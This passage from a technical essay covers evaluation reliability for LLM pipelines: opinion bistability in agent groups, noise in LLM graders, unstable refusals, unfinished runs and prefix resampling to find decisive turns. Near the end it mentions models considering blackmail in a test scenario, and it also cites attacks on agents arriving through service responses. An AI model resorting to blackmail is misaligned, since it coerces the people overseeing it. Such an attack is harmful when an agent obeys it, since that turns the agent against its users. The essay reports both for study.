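Deleting the earlier turns did no harm in this experiment because they contained nothing useful. In a support conversation they may contain the date of the payment, the result of a line test and a promise the system has made. A customer who has to repeat all this may give up. A restart also can't undo a refund, and if the record of it is deleted, the system might send another. A safer design keeps facts and completed actions in a separate record and deletes only the system's guesses. A summary that begins "Customer has a router fault"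 would carry the old label into the new conversation.

A restart also just samples the same classifier again. In the earlier example with "complaint" and "question", 61% of runs succeed. If the system could recognize every failed run and restart it once, and the second attempt were independent of the first, the success rate would rise to $0.61 + 0.39 \times 0.61 \approx 0.85$. At temperature zero, the same first message would usually get the same label again, and the restart would then achieve nothing. It would be better to start the new conversation with everything the customer has said so far, since the models that Laban and colleagues tested did almost as well with all the pieces of an instruction in one list as with the original instruction.

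### Two stable states in groups of agents

The best evidence for strict bistability among language models comes from groups. Suppose each member of a large group holds opinion A or B, and let $m$ be the share holding A minus the share holding B. If everyone agrees, $m$ is 1 or −1, and if the group is evenly divided, it is 0. When members tend to follow the majority, a simple model of the group's resting points is

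$$m = \tanh(bm)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and $b$ is the strength of conformity. If $b$ is 1 or less, the only solution is an even division. If $b = 1.5$, there are three solutions, at 0 and at about 0.86 and −0.86. At 0.86, about 93% of the group holds opinion A.

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side shows which solutions are stable. If $m$ starts at 0.10, a small majority, it rises to about 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44, and continues toward 0.86. If it starts at −0.10, it falls toward −0.86 in the same way. Zero is therefore the barrier, like the midpoint of the light switch. Near a solution, each step multiplies a small disturbance by $b(1-m^2)$. This factor is 1.5 at zero, so disturbances grow, and about 0.39 at ±0.86, so they shrink.

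De Marzo and colleagues found that real models follow this curve closely. In their simulations, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' current opinions and stated which one it supported. It had no memory and didn't see its own previous opinion. The probability that it chose A was

$$P(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the conformity, the same quantity as $b$ above, and $h$ is the model's own preference for A. With $h = 0$, the resting points are those of the simpler equation. A preference removes one of the two stable states if it is strong enough. At $\beta = 1.5$, this happens when $h$ is larger than about 0.14 in either direction.

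Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, $\beta$ and $h$ varied widely. With Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where the equation predicts two stable states. In one such pair, agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of fifty that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification ($m = -0.4$), some runs ended near full agreement on one option and some on the other. When 90% started with it, nearly all runs stayed there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every run ended at renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

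### Sweeping the pressure forward and back

If a system's final state depends on its starting state, that suggests it has two stable states. A sweep tests more directly whether history matters under identical conditions. De Marzo and colleagues ran one by adding "stubborn" agents, who never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary agents. They began with 30 stubborn supporters of B, gradually reduced that number to zero, and then added up to 30 stubborn supporters of A. Then they reversed the sequence. Each step began with the opinions left by the previous one.

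For the gender pair, the forward and backward curves separated, which is hysteresis in the strict sense. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group mostly held B when that number was rising and A when it was falling, and it switched abruptly only when the pressure was strong enough.

A gap between the two curves doesn't by itself show that a system has two stable states, because any system that responds slowly will lag behind a changing pressure. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), an agent without a stored mood had no loop between the curves. Adding a mood variable that changed gradually produced a loop with an area of 4.36, and giving the variable strong inertia raised the area to 21.19. A variable that only smooths its input has one resting value for each input, so the first loop comes from lag, not a second stable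 state.

Lag may also have widened the loop that De Marzo and colleagues measured. They allowed 50 updates after each change in pressure. If each update involved one agent, as in their description of the simulation, an agent updated only once on average before the pressure changed again. But another of their tests doesn't have this weakness. They added 35 stubborn supporters of B to a group that favoured A, waited for the group to switch, and then removed them. The group stayed at B. In the energy example, the group went back to renewable energy once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

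*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a network of 30 agents. Some agents were given a belief about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and the others could adopt it after learning how many of their neighbours had. Plausible temperatures nearly always spread through the network, and implausible ones rarely did. For temperatures of intermediate plausibility, the final number of believers in repeated runs of the same claim fell into two separate clusters, one high and one low.

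The sweep increased the share of permanent believers from zero and then reduced it again. Once the whole group believed the claim, it kept believing even with no permanent believers left. The area of the hysteresis loop was 0.067 for a plausible claim, 0.096 for a borderline one and 0.252 for an implausible one. An implausible claim needed a larger share of permanent believers to take hold, but belief in it lasted just as well.

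The prompts may explain part of this persistence. Agents without the belief were asked whether to adopt it, while agents that already held it were asked whether to maintain or abandon it. Banerjee and Moghaddas report that believers almost never abandoned the claim, so a consensus could last even if the agents had no influence on one another. Their study used only two small models, but the role of the prompt is directly relevant to a pipeline. A classifier asked "The current issue is a fault. Has it changed?" may keep its label much longer than one asked "What is the issue?"

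### Why group size matters

Even when a system has two stable states, repeated runs may all end in the same one. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that met in random pairs and scored points for choosing the same word. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To make large groups practical to simulate, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

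With GPT-4o and one pair of words, these were the chances of agreeing on the favoured word, and the chances that two separate runs would agree on different words:

| Agents in the group | Runs that chose the favoured word | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 0% |

A few chance choices at the start can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group they average out and every run follows nearly the same course. Flint and colleagues calculated that for many combinations of model and word pair, agreement on either word would be stable. Large groups still always reached the favoured word, because they all started from the same state and that state led to it. An engineer who only repeated runs from that state would see every run end on the same word and miss the second stable state.

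### One end state, or none

Some papers on long conversations use similar terms for different behaviour. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns and found that each model settled into its own characteristic style. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in much the same way. They also describe Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to symbolic, almost wordless messages.

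Each model has one of these end states, so they make repeated runs more alike. A system that sometimes sends a conversation to one model and sometimes to another could end in two distinct styles, but that would be branching between two systems with one stable state each.

The opposite pattern is *sensitive dependence*, in which tiny differences grow. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, committees of five agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. On a fully deterministic computer, exact repeats of a discussion gave identical results. But across 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting, the committees' preferences drifted apart, and the final decision often changed.

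The study also ran committees through commercial services at temperature zero and measured how fast repeated runs diverged. In one scenario, the distance between runs grew by about 2% per round for a uniform committee and about 10% for one that combined different models. Showing agents only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen slowed this growth in all four scenarios tested. Carrying less history forward can therefore make a system more predictable, as it did with restarts.

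Growing distances between runs don't show where the runs will end. They could spread over many outcomes or keep wandering. With two stable states, nearby runs come together again unless they start close to the barrier between the states. The committee study is compatible with such a barrier, but it didn't test whether a settled committee would return to its earlier state after being disturbed. It also doesn't claim mathematical chaos. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) models a single language model tipping from one kind of output to another, but a tip in one direction doesn't show that both sides are stable either.

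### From a group to a single classifier

The group results apply only partly to a pipeline with one turn classifier. They show that language models can produce strict bistability when each decision depends on many earlier decisions. A single classifier's decision usually depends on far fewer, and a new customer message can change the conditions on every turn.

Suppose a classifier follows the group equation with $\beta = 1.5$ and no preference, but receives only its own last label, and the customer's messages add no information. It repeats that label with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh 1.5) \approx 0.95$. A large group with the same conformity has two stable states, but this classifier is a Markov chain with $\lambda \approx 0.905$. After ten turns, 37% of the initial difference remains, and after fifty, less than 1%. There is also no barrier, because a single accidental "fault" makes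 "fault" the likely label from then on.

Now suppose the classifier's next label depends on the average, $m$, of its last five labels. If four are "billing" and one is "fault", $m$ is 0.6 and the next label is "billing" with probability 0.86. The system usually recovers from a single accidental label, and "fault" becomes the more likely choice only when most of the five labels are "fault". This is much closer to strict bistability, although a long enough series of accidental labels could still switch the outcome.

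Real models may not weigh old and new labels equally. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) tested models that were shown five observations of other agents' choices, four for one option and one for the other. Moving the minority observation from the oldest position to the newest raised the probability of the minority option by 0.677 in a 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.038 in a 32-billion-parameter model. If classifiers treat their own labels in the same way, one recent mistake could redirect the smaller model despite four correct labels before it. The mistake would have less effect on the larger model, but so might a correction.

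An engineer can test the provider's system directly by adapting the group experiments. The first step is to run the same case many times, setting the first label to "billing" in half of the runs and "fault" in the other half. The customer's messages should come from one fixed script that fits both tracks, with lines such as "It still isn't working." If the scripts differed, a lasting difference between the runs might only show that the system had responded appropriately to different facts. With identical scripts, any difference beyond chance must come from the system's own earlier output.

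The engineer then records what share of each half is on the refund track after every turn. In a chain with $\lambda = 0.85$, the difference between the halves would fall to 52 percentage points after four turns, 20 after ten and 4 after twenty. If it levels off well above zero instead, the engineer can disturb settled runs on each track, as in the earlier test for strict bistability, and check whether they return to that track.

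## When the grader changes its verdict and the system does not

The outcome of a run is also a label, and a language model grader can change its verdict for the same reasons a turn classifier changes its label. When transcripts are borderline, such as those that end with a partial credit and a promise to call back, the recorded outcomes can split even if the system did the same thing every time.

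Graders seem to vary most on cases where outcomes also vary. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a model checked the same answers against the same criteria three times. Any two of its verdicts agreed 94.9% of the time overall, but only 88.9% on criteria that some answers to a prompt met and others didn't. An engineer who studies split outcomes is selecting cases of this second kind.

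The rate of changed verdicts also varies widely between items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the majority. About a third of the pairs got the same choice every time, while a few came close to an even split. Yagubyan picked answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so some of the changes came from the order rather than from chance in the grader.

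### From the true rate to the recorded rate

A grader's *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that it passes a run that really succeeded, and its *specificity* $c$ is the probability that it fails a run that really failed. If $\theta$ is the true success rate, the recorded rate $p$ is

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term covers successes that the grader recognizes, and the second covers failures that it passes by mistake.

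Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, provide real values for both. In their benchmark, an agent carries out tasks in simulated phone apps for a simulated user who sends it pictures, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet grades the runs. Three experts also labeled 100 runs. By majority vote they passed 44, of which the grader passed 32, so its sensitivity was 0.727. Of the 56 runs that the experts failed, the grader failed 54, a specificity of 0.964. The formula gives

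$$0.727 \times 0.44 + 0.036 \times 0.56 = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34$$

The grader therefore recorded a success rate of 34%, while the experts found 44%. The same grader would record the internet provider's true rate of 61% as 46%.

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The best agent in the benchmark had a recorded success rate of 48.8%, which the correction raises to about 65%. But a sample with only 44 successes is compatible with sensitivities from about 0.58 to 0.84, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 56% to 83%. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every agent and every kind of run. If the grader passes good and bad runs about equally often, $s + c$ is close to 1. The denominator is then close to zero and, as *Bias and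 Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, the result becomes unstable.

These error rates don't show whether the grader gives similar runs the same verdict. When every run of a case succeeds and the transcripts are nearly identical, a grader whose verdicts are independent draws with a 0.727 chance of a pass will give two runs different verdicts about 40% of the time, even though the system is stable. A grader that always fails one kind of success, such as a refund that will arrive next month, will give all the runs of a case like that the same verdict, so the flip rate is zero. Both graders could have a sensitivity of 0.727 across a whole benchmark.

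### Grading every run several times

To tell these possibilities apart, an engineer can use a *crossed design*: run the case several times, store the transcripts, and have the grader read every transcript several times. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the probability that two gradings of the same run disagree, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ the probability that gradings of two different runs disagree. The variance of a yes/no score is half the probability that two independent draws differ, so

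$$V_{\text{grading}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{same}}, \qquad V_{\text{runs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Suppose the provider's engineer grades ten runs five times each and gets these results:

| Number of runs | Passes in five gradings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

Of the 50 gradings, 30 are passes. In each of the two mixed runs, six of the ten pairs of gradings disagree. The other eight runs have no disagreement, so $D_{\text{same}}$ is 12%. Gradings of different runs disagree 52% of the time. The variance is therefore 0.06 from grading and 0.20 from the runs, so the grader accounts for about 23% of the total. If the transcripts were interchangeable and every grading had a 60% chance of a pass, both probabilities of disagreement would be 48%, and all the variance would come from the grader.

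If each run is graded only once, $D_{\text{same}}$ is unknown and the two variances can't be separated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general and repeats each measurement three times.

Regrading can't detect an error that the grader makes consistently. If the grader always failed replies that end with an apology, for example, the error would look like a real difference between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes graders that repeat their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favour an answer because of its position. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the verdicts by hand, however consistent they are.

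Using several different graders reveals some of these consistent errors. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer 80 two-part questions ten times each, and the same five models graded every answer out of 10. They describe each score as a sum:

$$X_{ij\ell} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_{ij} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon_{ij\ell}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of question $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is the effect of the $j$-th answer to it, and $\gamma_\ell$ is how lenient or strict grader $\ell$ is. The last term covers everything else, including chance in the grading and a grader's reaction to a particular answer.

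For GPT-5.2, the variance between repeated answers was 0.076, the variance between graders was 0.339 and the remaining variance was 0.564. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between repeated answers was zero, meaning that any differences in the quality of their answers were too small to detect among the differences in grading.

A grader's leniency doesn't add variation between runs if the same grader scores all of them. But graders can differ in leniency: a small Qwen model gave itself an average score of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 5.99. An engineer who sends some runs to one grader and the rest to another could mistake such a gap for bistability in the system.

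### Refusals that change, and a grader that changes too

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B refuse a harmful request every time they receive it. Each model responded to each of 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help.

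Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of the 20 responses that have the most common label:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{20}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of responses with label $c$. One request for copyrighted material got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. The models' averages ranged from 0.938 to 0.965, and 18 to 28% of requests got more than one label.

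Larsen calls this last figure a flip rate, but it is not the probability that two runs differ, and it tends to grow with the number of responses. The next table gives the same measure for the five responses at a single temperature:

| Model | More than one label, temperature 0 | More than one label, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
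| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

For Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, 9.2% amounts to 81 requests. To check whether the grader caused any of these flips, Larsen looked for requests to which the model had given exactly the same response five times. There were 154, and for nine of them the grader did not give all five identical responses the same label. At least nine of the 81 flips therefore came from the grader alone.

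The true number is probably higher, because this check can't detect grader noise when the responses differ. If the grader had been equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, grader noise alone would have produced mixed labels for about 51 of them. This estimate is rough because requests with five identical responses may not be typical.

The same check on Llama found mixed labels for only one of 643 requests. The grader and its settings were the same, so its noise depended heavily on the text it graded. A grader's repeatability on one system may not hold for another. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

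Much of the instability was between neighbouring labels. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as full help lowered the share to 17.8%. A two-way label is therefore more stable here, but the result depends heavily on how borderline responses are classified.

Any count of cases with at least one failure also magnifies grader errors. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), the share of test configurations in which an agent behaved unsafely at least once rose with every added run, for every model. Grader errors can cause part of a rise like this. If a grader wrongly flags 3.6% of safe runs and each case is run ten times, it would flag at least one run in about 30% of the cases where every run was safe.

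### Newer and larger models

Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each temperature, and no person checked the labels. Later evidence suggests that larger models also change their refusals, though none of it repeats Larsen's experiment.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, at their default settings. Jordan took about 4,500 model-prompt pairs in which the model had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful prompts, and generated four new replies for each. Two graders labeled every reply, and a reply counted only if they agreed. In 399 pairs, about 9%, the model refused in some replies and not in others.

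Requiring agreement removes many errors by a single grader, but it also discards replies that really were borderline, so the 9% may be too low. That figure isn't comparable with Larsen's 18 to 28%, because Jordan started from prompts that a model had already refused and used fewer replies.

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to give a pseudo-scientific statement a numerical score. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another. Even at temperature zero, it refused in some runs and gave a score near 17 in others. Grading can hardly be the cause of these differences, because whether a reply contains a score is not a matter of judgment.

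*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 141 biology prompts with five replies each. Three graders labeled every reply as full help, partial help, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. All three graders chose different labels in 257 of 12,684 cases. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the graders disagreed only about the type of refusal, because the final label was a refusal or a non-response in 256 of those cases. But their rule for such ties picks the most restrictive label, and any three different labels include at least one refusal or non-response. The count therefore can't show that the graders agreed on whether the model had refused.

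### Repeated runs and repeated grades in one benchmark

Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for two large models. They ran the benchmark's 258 tasks three times from the start, and separately had the grader read a fixed set of runs three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the overall success rate, in percentage points:

| Agent | Repeated runs | Repeated grading of fixed runs |
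|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Ma and colleagues present these as two independent sources of variation, but the first column already includes the grader's noise because the grader also had to grade each new set of runs. Since variances add, the variance due to GPT-5.4's runs is $1.21^2 - 0.95^2 \approx 0.56$, a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and the grader accounts for about 62% of the total variance. For Kimi 2.6 the subtraction gives $-0.13$. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to set the estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does.

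These shares are very uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only three values. The 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 1.21 points runs from about 0.6 to 7.6 points. Still, the results show that grading noise can be as large as the noise between runs.

The overall score can also stay steady while the outcomes of many individual tasks change, because new successes and new failures cancel out. If tasks vary independently, the expected number with different recorded outcomes in two rounds is $2(n \times \text{SD})^2$, where $n$ is the number of tasks. For GPT-5.4 this is $2(258 \times 0.0121)^2$, or about 19 tasks. Regrading alone would change the recorded outcomes of about 12. An engineer who stored every grade for every task could count these changes directly.

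### Runs that never finish

Some runs end without an outcome to grade. Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, used a team of LLM agents to test the infotainment system of a car. The agents operate the menus on the screen and report either that a function works or that it has a bug. A run that uses up its retries or reaches its step limit ends in an error, with no verdict. Azevedo and colleagues repeated six tests five times each:

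| Test | Correct verdict | "Works" | "Bug" | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status bar | Works | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bluetooth switch | Works | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| System settings | Works | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Search for the Seats app | Works | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Wi-Fi access point switch | Works | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language selection | Bug | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In five tests, runs that reached a verdict never contradicted one another, and the variation came from unfinished runs. The paper describes all the tests this way, but in the Wi-Fi test one run reported that the function worked and two reported a bug.

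The results depend on how the four unfinished runs are counted. The 24 correct runs are 80% of all 30 runs, but 92% of the 26 that finished. Two tests look perfectly stable if the unfinished runs are left out, and fail one time in five if they count as failures. Neither description would help an engineer find the fault in those two tests, which was a retry limit.

Unfinished runs can also distort a comparison between systems. Azevedo and colleagues ran all 30 of their tests with the team of agents and with a single agent. On the first attempt, the team's accuracy was 54.5% and the single agent's was 40.0%, but each gave the correct verdict on 12 tests. The team's accuracy was higher only because it was calculated over the 22 tests the team finished, while the single agent finished all 30. The team did raise fewer false alarms, 10 instead of 18. An engineer may well prefer an unfinished test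 to a false alarm, but the accuracy figures don't show this tradeoff.

Leaving out unfinished runs can even hide one side of a split. In the provider's example, 60 of 100 runs are labeled "complaint", of which 57 succeed, and 40 are labeled "question", of which 4 succeed. Suppose 30 of the 36 failures after "question" are conversations that reached a turn limit. If the engineer drops them, most of the evidence that "question" leads to failure is lost, and the success rate rises from 61% to 87% (61 of 70 runs).

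*SpatialBench* (2025) counts every unfinished run as a failure, which avoids this problem but penalizes the system for crashes it may not have caused. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as a service outage, and counts the agent's own timeouts as failures. This rule is better, but a timeout still differs from a wrong answer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts in a coding benchmark were timeouts. Giving agents more time closed a 20-point gap between two versions of the software around GPT-5.4.

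Another option is to replace interrupted runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) did this after infrastructure problems stopped 126 runs, and selected the runs to include by their completion time and status, never by their scores. This prevents anyone from rerunning a case until it succeeds. It doesn't fully remove the bias, because an outage at a random moment is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one. If one branch takes longer, its runs will need replacing more often, and some replacements will follow the shorter branch.

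It is therefore safest to record "unfinished" as a third outcome, together with the reason and the last label the run received. The engineer can then give the success rate as a range, which in the example with 30 unfinished conversations runs from 61% if all of them would have failed to 91% if all would have succeeded. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) also reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments got a score, and it doesn't count the missing ones as refusals. That choice can affect a safety result. In *RefusalBench*, counting replies with no usable content as refusals raised the overall refusal rate from 30.2% to 31.5%.

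A grading can also fail. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) excluded 4.6% of its 28,812 gradings because the software couldn't read a verdict in the grader's reply. Failed gradings need a separate entry in the log because the run is complete and the engineer only has to grade it again.

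## How to find the turn at which runs part

Two runs of the same case usually differ in wording from the first reply onward, so the first difference between them is rarely the one that decided the outcome. A better way to find the decisive turn is *prefix resampling*, in which an engineer keeps one run fixed up to a chosen point and has the system generate the rest many times. If 60% of the continuations succeed from one point and only 10% from the next, something between the two points made success much less likely.

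Let $h_t$ be everything that exists at the end of turn $t$, including stored data as well as the transcript. The quantity to estimate is

$$V(t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this the prefix value in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. $V(0)$ is the overall success rate of the case, and $V$ ends at 1 if the run succeeds or 0 if it fails. In a failed run, the drops from turn to turn, minus any recoveries, therefore add up to $V(0)$. Every failed run has a largest drop, but it may not be large enough to single out one turn.

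### The procedure

1. Run the case about twenty times. Log every node's exact input and output, the settings, and any data that the system stored or changed. Continue only if the outcomes are mixed.
2. Align the runs by turn, node and round of any loop. (Aligning them by position in the log fails as soon as one run goes round a loop an extra time.) Note where labels or chosen actions first differ.
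3. Choose a failed run. For each turn, restore the system to its state at the end of that turn.
4. From each restored state, generate the rest of the conversation $K$ times with new random draws, and grade every result.
5. Estimate $V(t)$ as the share of continuations that succeed, and find the largest drop.
6. Generate fresh continuations on both sides of that drop to check that it is real.
7. Within that turn, repeat the search node by node, freezing the run just before and just after each node.
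8. If the drop occurs at the classifier, substitute the other label and compare the outcomes.

In the earlier example with "complaint" and "question", $V$ falls from 0.61 to 0.10 when the classifier picks "question" and rises to 0.95 when it picks "complaint". Different runs of one case can fail at different turns, so it helps to repeat the search on several runs.

Regenerating from an early turn also regenerates every later one, so a failed run may well succeed when it restarts from a turn that did no harm. Subtracting consecutive values of $V$ avoids blaming that turn. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead chooses the latest step from which regenerating still has a clear chance of rescuing the run. The two rules can disagree, since the last chance to rescue a run may come well after the largest drop in $V$.

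### How large a jump has to be

The standard error of an estimate from $K$ continuations is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. With ten continuations and $V$ near 0.5, it is 0.16. A drop is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.22. The table gives the worst case, with the two values on either side of 0.5:

| Continuations per point | Standard error of $V(t)$ | Smallest observed drop that is significant at the 5% level | True drop that the test finds four times in five | Continuations for 20 points |
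|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 200 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 640 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 8,000 |

A continuation from a late turn is short, so 200 continuations spread evenly over a conversation cost about as much as 100 complete runs.

Searching many turns also makes it more likely that a large drop will appear by chance. If $V$ stayed at exactly 0.5 throughout, ten continuations at each of 20 points would still produce an apparent drop of 0.4 or more about two-thirds of the time. The fresh continuations in step 6 guard against this.

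An inaccurate grader makes real drops look smaller, multiplying each one by $s + c - 1$, where $s$ and $c$ are its sensitivity and specificity. With the values from the phone-app benchmark in the previous section, 0.727 and 0.964, the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 would appear as 0.35 instead of 0.51, and ten continuations would often be too few to detect it.

Shen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching in stages. They generated 8 continuations at checkpoints five or ten steps apart, then worked inward wherever neighbouring checkpoints differed by at least 0.25. Finally, they increased the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop they had narrowed down. A search like this can miss a drop if the run recovers before the next checkpoint.

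The search still used an average of 331 continuations per run, including 55 used only to test LLM judges. In simulations based on the measured curves, the search without those 55 found the exact step in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%. A *point of no return*, the earliest step from which $V$ stays very low, is easier to establish. If none of 24 continuations from a step succeeds, one can conclude with 95% confidence that $V$ at that step is below about 0.10.

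### Where a coding agent lost its chances

Shen and colleagues used this search on a coding agent that attempted 150 real software repairs eight times each. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in all eight attempts on 77 repairs and in none on 28. Only 21 repairs had between two and six successes, and the 47 failed runs in the study came from those 21 repairs.

In one run, the agent was looking for a bug in a plotting library and had just read the relevant part of the code. From there, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. The agent then decided that the fault must be in a different part and ran a harmless search command to find it. After that step, none of 32 continuations succeeded. Three LLM judges that read the transcript placed the first mistake eleven steps later, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth placed it 43 steps after the drop.

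Most decisive steps were equally unremarkable. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something, and in 35 of the 47 runs the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit. A changed label in a customer-service pipeline may be as easy to overlook, because the reply it leads to can look sensible.

The four judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. This count is hard to interpret because the search itself often misses the exact step. A better test is whether $V$ fell at the steps the judges named. Of 95 such steps, 64 showed no drop, and only 4 showed a drop of 0.2 or more. The judges clearly missed most of the large drops, though some of the 64 steps may have had small ones. With 16 continuations on each side, a true drop of 0.1 would measure as zero or less about a third of the time.

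### Testing the label itself

Even a label with no effect can look harmful in the log if an impatient tone drives both the label and the outcome. Suppose that by the fourth turn, half of the simulated customers sound impatient. The classifier labels 80% of the impatient ones and 20% of the calm ones "complaint". Impatient customers end up satisfied 30% of the time and calm ones 80% of the time, whatever the label. The log will show these success rates:

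$$\text{after "complaint": } 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.40$$

$$\text{after "question": } 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.80 = 0.70$$

The 30-point gap comes entirely from the customers' mood. If the engineer sets the label by hand, both groups succeed 55% of the time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give a real example of a misleading figure. In a safety benchmark for AI agents, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from services, which makes that route look dangerous. But 84.6% of the labeled test cases used that route. After adjusting for the kind of attack, they found no clear difference between the routes.

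The decisive test is *label substitution*, the earlier test for branching, in which the engineer sets the label by hand and keeps everything before it fixed. For a frozen history $h$, the effect of the label $L$ is

$$\tau = P(\text{success} \mid h, L \leftarrow \text{"complaint"}) - P(\text{success} \mid h, L \leftarrow \text{"question"})$$

The arrow means the engineer has set the label. In the first-turn example, $\tau = 0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85$. Ten continuations with each label would almost always be enough to detect a difference that large.

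Substitution also reveals effects that can be hard to detect from the drop in $V$. If the classifier picks "complaint" with probability $q$, labeling the turn "question" lowers $V$ by only $q\tau$. With $q = 0.6$, the drop is 0.51. With $q = 0.05$, $V$ would fall from 0.14 to 0.10, and detecting the drop reliably would take more than 900 continuations on each side, even though the label would still change the success rate by 85 points.

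The engineer also has to decide what to do about the classifier's written reason. If the label is "complaint" but the reason still describes a question, the planner receives a contradiction that would rarely occur in normal use. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters by inserting sentences, such as expressions of doubt, into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail in a test scenario. Sentences written by a person or taken from other reasoning had little effect on the final decision, much less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point.

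To avoid a contradiction between the label and the reason, the engineer can rerun the classifier on its stored input until it has produced both labels, then continue from each complete output. This measures the combined effect of the label and the reason, while changing only the label measures the label's effect alone. The choice of method matters most when a model reads the label as context, since code that branches on a label follows it regardless of the reason. Similarly, in QUIVER, forcing a change to the switch redirected more runs than forcing a change to the label that the planner only read.

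The engineer should run the comparison batch through the same steps, restoring the state and writing the original label back in. Otherwise, a side effect of restoring the state could look like an effect of the label.

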